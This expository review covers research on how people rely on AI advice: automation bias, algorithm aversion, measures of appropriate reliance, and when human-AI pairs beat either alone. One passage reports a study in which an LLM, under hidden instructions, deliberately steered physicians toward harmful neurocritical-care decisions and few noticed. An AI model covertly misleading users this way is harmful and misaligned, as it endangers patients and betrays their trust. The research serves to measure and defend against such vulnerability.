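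Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the gap on the three with flawed advice was about 28 points. The course did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice, and whether it helped is unknown because everyone took it. Like the mammography experiment, the trial compares wrong advice with right advice, and its design also fixed how often the advice was wrong. If an LLM made such errors in 5% of cases, a 28-point loss on each would lower the average score by only 1.4 points. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 physicians and a newer model, found that cues about the likely accuracy of the advice raised scores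 by 7.6 points.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the errors arose naturally. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an LLM's answers with the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

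The physicians had also rated whether each source supported the LLM's answer. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the LLM's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, and they do not prove that the citations caused the change, because physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously. But the physicians had just assessed the sources, so they probably did not accept wrong answers simply because they failed to look at them.

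Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested deliberate deception. They gave 225 physicians from 42 countries real, anonymised cases from their own field, neurocritical care. Each physician worked with the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct decisions and the other towards harmful ones.

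| | Model steering towards correct decisions | Model steering towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Experience did not clearly protect physicians. Only two suspected that the AI was systematically steering them, although 49 of the 190 who made harmful decisions reported something unusual about it. The experiment measures how vulnerable doctors are to a deliberately misleading LLM, not how often an ordinary LLM misleads them. Automation bias may also not explain every harmful decision, because an LLM can give false reasons for a harmful treatment, and a doctor may be persuaded by those reasons without giving the advice extra weight because it came from a machine.

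### Rejecting better advice

Other experiments have found that people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. They then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

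In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave the same numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from another person.

Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had seen an algorithm err, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no record of the algorithm's errors. People may well start with high expectations of machines and lose confidence after seeing them make mistakes. In work by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, most participants predicted that an automated aid would do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might err raised trust in it, even among people who knew that it had made twice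 as many errors as they had.

Whether people prefer an algorithm's advice also depends on the alternative. Someone can prefer an algorithm to a stranger and still prefer their own opinion to both, and people tend to give their own opinion too much weight whoever the adviser is. Logg and colleagues found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who discounted the advice and so became less accurate. An essay summarised in Medical Economics reports algorithm aversion in roughly 75% of studies, with the strongest effects among highly trained experts such as physicians. That figure depends heavily on how many researchers chose each study design, so it does not mean that 75% of people, or of doctors, reject good advice.

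Labelling advice as coming from an AI can still lead people to act against their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a game in which players studied a partner's record before deciding whether to cooperate. Among players who thought the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

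The same people can both accept bad advice and reject good advice. The table compares two experiments in which participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice.

| | Knee scans | Dermatology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, advice right: changed to the right answer | 46 of 284 (16%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| Person right, advice wrong: gave up the right answer | 21 of 223 (9%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

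The dermatology physicians were more open to both good and bad advice than the radiologists were. If the radiologists had been more trusting, they might have corrected more of their errors, but they would probably also have abandoned more right answers. Both groups would have benefited from better discrimination, the ability to tell when advice is right and when it is wrong.

### A novice with a very good aid

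Suppose a novice has to answer yes or no in 1,000 cases. Alone, she would be right in 70% of them. Her aid is right in 95%, its errors are unrelated to hers, and she can't tell when it is wrong. If she always follows it, she will be wrong in all 50 cases where it is wrong, but alone she would have been wrong in only 15 of them. An experimenter who looked only at those 50 cases would see her errors more than triple and might diagnose severe automation bias.

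But the novice and the aid disagree in 320 cases, and the aid is right in 285 of these. She gets 950 cases right by always following it, instead of 700. She gives the advice no more weight than the evidence warrants, so she is not biased under the definition used here. Jovchevski and colleagues likewise accept that deference can be rational when a system is reliably much better than people at something they cannot check.

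The conclusion changes if she can recognise some of the cases where the aid is weak. Suppose 40 of its 50 errors fall among 100 blurred scans. The aid is then right on only 60% of the blurred scans, while she is right on 70% of them. She should trust herself on blurred scans and the aid on the rest, which would give her 960 right answers out of 1,000. If she knows this and still follows the aid every time, she is biased, although she is right 95% of the time. The students in the flight simulator were in a similar position, because their gauges were always right. The best argument against calling them biased is that checking the gauges took attention away from the joystick.

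A novice who defers to the aid sensibly, without bias, will still catch none of its errors, so she is no use to a hospital that employs her as a safeguard. People also sometimes follow advice they do not believe. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment tools because the tools reduced the professional risk of a decision, although many of them did not consider the tools particularly reliable. An experiment that records only whether people follow wrong advice cannot distinguish this self-protection from automation bias or from the novice's sensible deference.

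## What it means to rely on advice appropriately

The Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to use risk-assessment tools for their own protection were relying on something they did not much trust. Conversely, a doctor may think highly of a program but ignore it on a busy morning because it takes too long to open. To judge whether people rely on advice too much or too little, researchers need to measure what people do and compare it with a standard. They broadly agree on how to measure it but not on which standard to use.

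### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Most later researchers use this distinction. Trust is the expectation that a machine or a person will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the machine, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on that intention. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

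Lee and See call relying on automation too much misuse and relying on it too little disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills fell into disuse when they rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

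Trust is badly calibrated if its overall level is too high or too low for what the machine can do, and it has poor resolution if it hardly changes when the machine's capability does. The novice's aid in the earlier example was right on 95% of scans overall, but on only 60% of blurred ones. If she assumed it had a 95% chance of being right on every scan, her trust would be well calibrated on average but have no resolution, so she couldn't use it to decide which advice to reject.

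Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for observing what people do, though they are easy to run and researchers have often used them that way. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but their scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Such ratings also can't show whether the advice people followed was good.

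### The usual definition and Schemmer's two ratios

By the usual definition, people rely on advice appropriately if they accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. The definition is unclear about what counts as accepting advice. If a radiologist and a program independently make the same mistake, the final diagnosis matches the wrong advice even though the advice didn't influence it.

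Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. This requires the judge-advisor set-up. The researchers then calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

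relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would have perfect discrimination. Schemmer and colleagues consider this unattainable in practice because some AI errors follow no detectable pattern.

The knee study shows how much the choice of cases matters:

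| Readings counted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All readings | Final answer wrong in 103 of 306 with wrong advice (34%) | Final answer wrong in 249 of 1,242 with right advice (20%) |
| Only those where the first answer and the advice differed in correctness | 21 of 223 (9%) | 238 of 284 (84%) |

When the advice differed from their first answer, the radiologists hardly over-relied on it (a relative self-reliance of 0.91, in Schemmer's terms) and ignored most of the advice that could have helped them (a relative AI reliance of 0.16). They seem more prone to over-reliance only if we also count the readings where the advice confirmed their first answer.

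Schemmer and colleagues tried out the ratios on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, answering once before seeing the AI's answer and once after. For half the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.30 | 0.39 |
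| Relative self-reliance | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in relative AI reliance was of borderline significance, and the small fall in relative self-reliance was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighting reduced under-reliance. They also take the relative self-reliance of 0.72 among people who saw only the verdict as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. This is doubtful, because those people switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Someone who switched at random would produce the same pattern, since the two ratios add up to 1 for anyone who can't tell right advice from wrong. The participants kept most of their right answers mainly because they seldom switched. With highlighting, the rates were 39% and 31%, which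 suggests a limited ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Looking at both ratios together guards against the common mistake of treating greater readiness to follow advice as better discrimination between right and wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so people became readier to follow both right and wrong advice. A single overall score can hide this, because when most advice is right, people can improve the score simply by following more of it. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by two to four percentage points. Their effect on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is no evidence of better discrimination.

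The ratios do not show how much reliance is enough. Schemmer and colleagues set the standard at synergy, which neither group in their experiment reached. That standard makes sense in the situation they have in mind, where the AI's errors follow a pattern people can learn. It gives an odd result for the novice who could not tell when her aid was wrong. She did best by always following the aid, but she would fail the standard because she only equalled the aid's score.

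### What researchers measure, and on whom

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used the usual definition and ten used Schemmer's approach. The other two examined the AI's "dominance" by sorting every combination of first answer, advice and final answer according to whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Thirteen experiments reported over-reliance but only eight under-reliance, so researchers have studied over-reliance more.

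Even the term "over-reliance" has no settled meaning. The usual definition, which Raees and Papangelis give in a table, includes errors that the person and the AI shared from the start, but the formula in their appendix counts only correct answers that people abandoned because of the advice. Two teams could apply these definitions to the same data and reach opposite conclusions, as the knee study shows.

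The choice of participants limits the findings further. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and seven used a simulated AI. The tasks included identifying birds, solving mazes and judging hotel reviews. Crowd workers have little knowledge to check the advice against and lose little by being wrong, unlike a radiologist, who has years of training and is responsible for a patient. The rates of over-reliance in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often professionals will accept bad advice, although the methods of measurement may still be useful for studying them.

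All these measures also need a correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may not have one. If somebody asks an LLM whether to move back home to care for a parent, a researcher can record whether they took the advice but cannot score that choice as right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis see the same problem with much of generative AI's output, so these measures cover only part of what people now ask LLMs to do.

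### Judging by hindsight

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers should judge a decision by what the person could have known. In their example, someone takes an umbrella because of a weather forecast, and it stays dry. Taking the umbrella was still sensible if rain was likely enough.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, including Hullman and Hartline, 2024) raises the same objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. If advice has a 90% chance of being right, following it is usually the best choice, but one time in ten the advice will be wrong and a researcher will mark the choice as over-reliance. The definition also makes no distinction between following an AI that was slightly less likely than you to be right and following one that was far less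 likely.

Guo and colleagues add that the usual definition can produce contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the AI more. But when researchers apply the definition to these results, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed the AI less.

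Their alternative is to compare the person with an ideal decision-maker. She sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and must choose one of the two answers. She does not know which is right, but she knows how likely each is to be right given what she can see. The framework needs these quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level, γ | Share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI | γ = Pr(final decision = advice, given that advice ≠ first answer) |
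| Rational baseline, R₀ | Score from always using whichever of the two is better on average | R₀ = max(person's average score, AI's average score) |
| Rational benchmark, R | Score of the ideal decision-maker, who chooses case by case | R = average over cases of max(expected score of first answer, expected score of advice) |
| Value of combining, Δ | The most that choosing case by case can add | Δ = R − R₀ |
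| Benchmark at a fixed reliance level, Rᵐ(γ) | Best score the ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person | R, under the condition that her reliance level is γ |
| Actual performance, B | The real person's average score with the AI | B = average score of final decisions |

A person over-relies if their reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower. Guo and colleagues then divide the gap between the benchmark and the actual score into two parts:

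reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ(γ)) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ(γ) − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The score can be accuracy, money or any other scale, so a hospital that considers a missed tumour ten times as bad as a false alarm can score errors that way.

### One hundred scans

Suppose a radiologist gives a yes-or-no answer on 100 scans, first alone and then with an AI's advice.

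| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right at first | 60 | 10 |
| Radiologist wrong at first | 20 | 10 |

Working alone, the radiologist gets 70 scans right and the AI gets 80 right. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree only when exactly one of them is right. This happens on 30 scans, 12 of which are visibly blurred.

| Disagreements | AI right | Radiologist right | Total |
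|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scans | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Clear scans | 17 | 1 | 18 |

The rational baseline is 80, the score from always following the AI, which beats always ignoring it. The ideal decision-maker does better by using the blur as a cue. She keeps the radiologist's answer on the 12 blurred scans and gets 9 right, and follows the AI on the 18 clear ones and gets 17 right. Adding the 60 scans on which both were right gives a rational benchmark of 60 + 9 + 17 = 86. The value of combining is 86 − 80 = 6 scans. The ideal reliance level is 60%, because she follows the AI on 18 of the 30 remaining scans.

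The real radiologist ignores the blur and follows the AI in a random half of the disagreements. On average, she ends up correct on 10 of the 20 scans that only the AI got right and 5 of the 10 that only she got right, for a score of 60 + 10 + 5 = 75. Her reliance level is 50%, so she under-relies.

To separate the two losses, we need the best score anyone could get by following the AI in exactly 15 of the 30 disagreements. The ideal decision-maker would choose all 15 from the clear scans:

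- On these 15 scans, the AI is right in 17 out of 18 on average, which gives 15 × 17/18 = 14.17 right answers.
- On the other 3 clear scans, she has to keep the radiologist's answer, which gives 3 × 1/18 = 0.17.
- On the 12 blurred scans, she also keeps the radiologist's answer, which gives 9.

With the 60 scans on which both were right, the total is 83.33. The losses are therefore:

reliance loss = (86 − 83.33) ÷ 6 = 0.44

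discrimination loss = (83.33 − 75) ÷ 6 = 1.39

Together they come to 1.83, which exceeds 1 because the radiologist scored below the baseline of 80. She lost about three times as much by following the AI on the wrong scans as by following it too rarely.

A researcher who used the usual definition would reach a different conclusion. The AI was wrong on 20 scans, and the radiologist's final answer matched its advice on 15 of them. She had been wrong from the start on 10 of those and gave up a right answer on the other 5. The AI was right on 80 scans, and she rejected its advice on 10. Because she accepted 75% of the wrong advice and rejected only 12.5% of the right advice, the researcher would report over-reliance and might tell her to trust the AI less. If she did so without learning to use the blur, her score would fall. At a reliance level of 40%, she would get 74 scans right.

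By the same count, even the ideal decision-maker, who makes the best possible use of the information on the screen, would appear to over-rely. Her final answer would match the advice on 11 of the 20 scans where it was wrong, and she would reject it on only 3 of the 80 where it was right.

Schemmer's ratios avoid this mistake because they leave out the shared errors. The radiologist scores 0.5 on both, which correctly shows that she cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice. But her ratios would be the same if the AI were right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements instead of 20, even though she would then be following it too often.

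A weakness of Guo and colleagues' framework is that it can count reliance as excessive even when it improves a person's score. Suppose the radiologist follows the AI every time. Her score rises from 75 to 80, but her reliance level is now 100%, above the ideal 60%, so by their definition she over-relies. Her reliance loss rises from 0.44 to 1, while her discrimination loss falls to 0. Yet always following the AI is the best policy for someone who cannot use the blur. The "appropriate" level is appropriate only for a person who can discriminate as well as the ideal decision-maker, so setting it as a target for everyone would be a mistake.

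### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In the most revealing, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school entrance test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss. People would therefore have gained little from a general warning to be more sceptical, but might have gained a good deal from information about which questions the AI tended to get wrong.

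In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the experiment was badly suited to testing for synergy. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

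The size of these losses depends on which cues the ideal decision-maker can use. Scans can be grouped as blurred or clear, but every hotel review is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that the observed cases fully captured how cases and answers are related. When no two cases are alike, this assumption in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the right answer to each. In the example above, she would resolve all 30 disagreements correctly, raising the benchmark from 86 to 90. The framework then reintroduces some of the hindsight it was meant to remove. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions, which makes the general pattern more credible than any exact figure.

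They also acknowledge that the framework assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not yet cover a doctor who settles on a dose halfway between her own estimate and the AI's. Discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves, and these problems would call for different remedies.

### What participants were never told

Hullman and colleagues argue that many experiments withhold information that even an ideal decision-maker would need. In their view, researchers should call a decision biased only if participants knew the options, how the researchers would score them, and enough about the cases and the advice to work out which option was best. Participants need not do this calculation, but it must be possible.

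Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights using a model that predicts delays. Participants are told that the model is 80% accurate and that each wrong decision costs them 50 cents, but not how often flights are late. Suppose the model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the prediction has an 80% chance of being right, and the participant should not book. If only 10 in 100 are late, the model correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 punctual ones, so the prediction has only a 31% chance of being right, and the participant should book. Without knowing how common delays are, even a perfect reasoner can't tell whether to accept the advice. Participants wouldn't need this figure if the screen showed the chance that each prediction was right, but it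 shows only a "confidence" value, with no explanation of what it means.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, to find out how common the problem is. Their standard applied to 39, and in all 39 the researchers had drawn conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only seven of these had given participants enough information in every condition, and another three had done so in some conditions. Four reported too little to tell. Researchers also often paid participants by one rule and judged them by another. Only seven of the 39 experiments clearly used the same rule for both, and at least 14 paid participants a flat fee.

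A more recent experiment by Schemmer and colleagues has a similar problem. Their AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose reviews so that it would be right on exactly half. They gave participants a general idea of how the AI worked, two practice reviews with feedback and 12 cents for each correct answer, but did not tell them how accurate it was. The participants, who were right about 55% of the time on their own, ignored most of the advice that would have corrected them. Schemmer and colleagues call this severe under-reliance, but that judgement depends on knowing which advice was right. On these reviews, anyone who could not tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore the AI altogether.

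The critique weakens claims that people over-relied, under-relied or reasoned badly in experiments that did not give them the means to do better. It does not affect findings about cause and effect. If researchers assign people to conditions at random and those with an AI are more accurate, the AI made them more accurate, whatever they knew about it. A finding that explanations make people follow wrong advice more often also stands, though it does not show that those people were irrational.

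Professionals may already know much of the information that the older experiments leave out. A radiologist, for example, has a fair idea how common tumours are. But Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment that depends on such knowledge also tests whether participants' beliefs match the researchers' choice of cases, and the two can differ widely. In the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan, the planted errors affected half of one group's cases, probably far more than the physicians' experience would have led them to expect. Physicians who trusted the recommendations as much as ordinary ones deserve would have done badly, so their scores alone do not show whether they were biased.

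## When a person and an AI together beat either alone

A hospital that buys a diagnostic aid usually hopes for augmentation, meaning that its radiologists do better with the AI than without it. Synergy also requires that they do better with the AI than the AI does alone. The radiologists in the knee study achieved slight augmentation but no synergy.

### What the experiments found on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

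| Comparison | Average effect (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against whichever was better alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
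| Synergy in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, the aids helped people considerably, but whichever of the person or the AI was better alone would have done better than the two together. The results depended heavily on which one was better. Where it was the AI, people gained a lot from its help (an augmentation of 0.74) but still did worse than the AI alone. An aid can therefore help people most on tasks where, judged by accuracy, there is the least reason to let them decide.

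In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks suit human-AI pairs because the person can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the AI. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to establish that pairs outperform either alone on them.

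Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one set of experiments, and only in the second did people working with an AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. When people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which scored 73% by itself. When people identified birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that scored 73% by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

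The original experiments complicate that explanation. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) used a simulated AI whose errors fell mostly on two kinds of case in each task. Some participants saw only the AI's answers, while others also saw a note, whenever one of those cases came up, about how often the AI got them wrong. In both tasks, only the participants who saw the notes did significantly better than people without an AI. On one pair of similar woodpeckers, participants who saw the AI's answers without notes did worse than people without an AI, because being good at recognising birds did not help them know when to reject the advice.

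The notes also showed the hotel participants that the AI was right on only 40% of very short reviews and 20% of those with many exclamation marks. Since every review was either genuine or fake, participants could have scored 87% by reversing the AI's answer on these reviews and following it on the rest, but they missed this opportunity.

The pooled averages have several limits:

- A statistic called I², here 97.7%, estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. With a figure this high, the average is a poor forecast for any particular system.
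- In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. The averages therefore describe one way of working together.
- Participants had little chance to learn about the AI. The typical experiment was a single session without outcome feedback, as Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*.
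- The search ended in mid-2023, before most experiments with LLMs.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers newer systems, using AI agents to find, read and pool experiments on generative AI. By October 2026, the agents had gathered 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. Augmentation averaged +0.53 and synergy −0.35. Without outlying experiments, the synergy figure was −0.20, still significantly negative. The agents may have made mistakes that the team's small checks did not catch, and only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. Still, the two analyses share almost no experiments, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the lack of synergy was limited to older AI.

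### The condition for synergy

Campagner and colleagues work out what has to happen, case by case, for a pair to beat both of its members. They start from eight "reliance patterns", which are the eight rows of the knee table: every combination of right and wrong for the first answer, the advice and the final answer. Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. On those cases the person, the AI and the pair are all right or all wrong, so the cases cannot separate their scores. Only four patterns can, here applied to the earlier example of 100 scans:

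| What happened | Name given by Campagner and colleagues | Radiologist who ignores the blur | Ideal decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, adopts good advice | Beneficial over-reliance | 10 | 17 |
| Person wrong, rejects good advice | Detrimental self-reliance | 10 | 3 |
| Person right, rejects bad advice | Beneficial self-reliance | 5 | 9 |
| Person right, adopts bad advice | Detrimental over-reliance | 5 | 1 |

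The pair and the AI both get a case right when the person adopts good advice, and both get it wrong when the person adopts bad advice. They differ only when the person overrules the AI. In the same way, the pair differs from the person alone only when the person gives way. This leads to two equations:

pair's score − AI's score = bad advice rejected − good advice rejected

pair's score − person's score = good advice adopted − bad advice adopted

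Synergy requires both differences to be positive. With the AI's help, the radiologist gets 75 scans right, which is 5 fewer than the AI's 80 (5 − 10 = −5) and 5 more than the 70 she would get alone (10 − 5 = +5). The ideal decision-maker gets 86 right, which is 6 more than the AI (9 − 3 = +6) and 16 more than the radiologist alone (17 − 1 = +16).

For the pair to beat either alone, the person must be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI, and the AI must be right in more than half of those where they defer to it. The radiologist was right in only a third of the disagreements. If she picks at random which ones to overrule, she will do worse than the AI however often she overrules it.

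The equations only restate the goal of synergy as behaviour that a researcher can count, and do not explain how anyone achieves it. They also assume that when the person and the AI give the same answer, it becomes the final answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that with more than two options, a pair may settle on one that neither member proposed. People also sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares. Campagner and colleagues allow for this by taking the number of shared wrong answers that the person corrected, subtracting the number of shared right answers that the person changed to wrong ones, and adding the result to both differences.

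### Seven clinical cases and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on the knee study and six other sets of clinical data with the same set-up.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Bad advice rejected | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
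| Small-bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

In all seven tasks, clinicians adopted more good advice than bad. In the last three, they also rejected more bad advice than good, and clinicians and AI together beat either alone. Clinicians alone also did better than the AI alone in those three tasks, which matches the pattern in the meta-analysis. The X-ray result is the most striking, but it comes from only 12 images.

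Campagner and colleagues call the failure in the other four tasks a "dominance trap", suggesting that a strong AI can lead people to rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors. Their own counts better fit the explanation that clinicians lost synergy by rejecting good advice. In the four failures, clinicians rejected between 59% and 84% of the good advice. They resisted bad advice at least as well as clinicians in the three successes did: those who were right at first held out against 85% to 91% of it, compared with 64% to 90% in the successes.

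Arithmetic explains part of the result. When the AI is more accurate than the person, there are more cases where only the AI is right than where only the person is, so the same habit of overruling the AI does more damage. The result can be explained without a loss of vigilance, although seven data sets cannot rule one out.

The colitis data also show that synergy is possible without appropriate reliance. Clinicians rejected 345 of the 519 pieces of good advice that could have corrected them, which is poor by the measures in the previous section. They still beat the AI because they rejected even more bad advice.

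### When synergy is impossible

Mathematicians and computer scientists have looked for conditions that rule out synergy. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and assume that on each type the pair's average error falls somewhere between the person's and the AI's. Under this assumption, synergy is impossible if either the person or the AI is at least as good as the other on every type. It is also impossible if the person gives the AI the same weight on every type, because the pair's overall error then falls between the person's and the AI's.

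In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, using two equally common types of patient record. The figures are average errors in grades, so lower is better.

| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type of record | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second type of record | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor achieves synergy by giving the AI a weight of 75% on the first type and 25% on the second. If the doctor and the AI had each performed more evenly across the two types, the same weights might not have produced synergy. For example, with errors of 1 and 0.5 for the doctor and 0.35 and 0.65 for the AI, each would have the same average error alone as before, but the pair's average would be 0.53, slightly worse than the AI's.

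However, patients with the second type of record get worse grading than they would from the doctor alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, synergy always leaves at least one type of patient worse off in this way. If every type benefited, the AI would have to be better than the doctor on every type, which rules out synergy. This harm matters a great deal if the types correspond to, say, ethnic groups.

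These results need not hold for real pairs, because a person's errors and an AI's may cancel out. If a doctor grades a patient one point too high and the AI grades the same patient one point too low, their average is exactly right. The pair's error is then smaller than either member's, which cannot happen in the model. This is why independent judgements combined by a statistical rule often achieve synergy.

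Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study yes-or-no questions on which both parties give well-calibrated probabilities. For example, of the patients to whom a doctor gives a 90% chance of being ill, 90% are ill. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into an answer will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party. The only exceptions are rules that in effect always defer to the same party, unless the other is completely certain.

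The following example, built using the method of their proof, shows how this can happen. The doctor and the AI swap roles halfway through 640 patients, so each gives the first estimate for half of each group.

| Patients | One party's estimate | The other's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 40% | Healthy |
| 540 | 90% | 100% | Ill |
| 40 | 100% | 40% | Ill |

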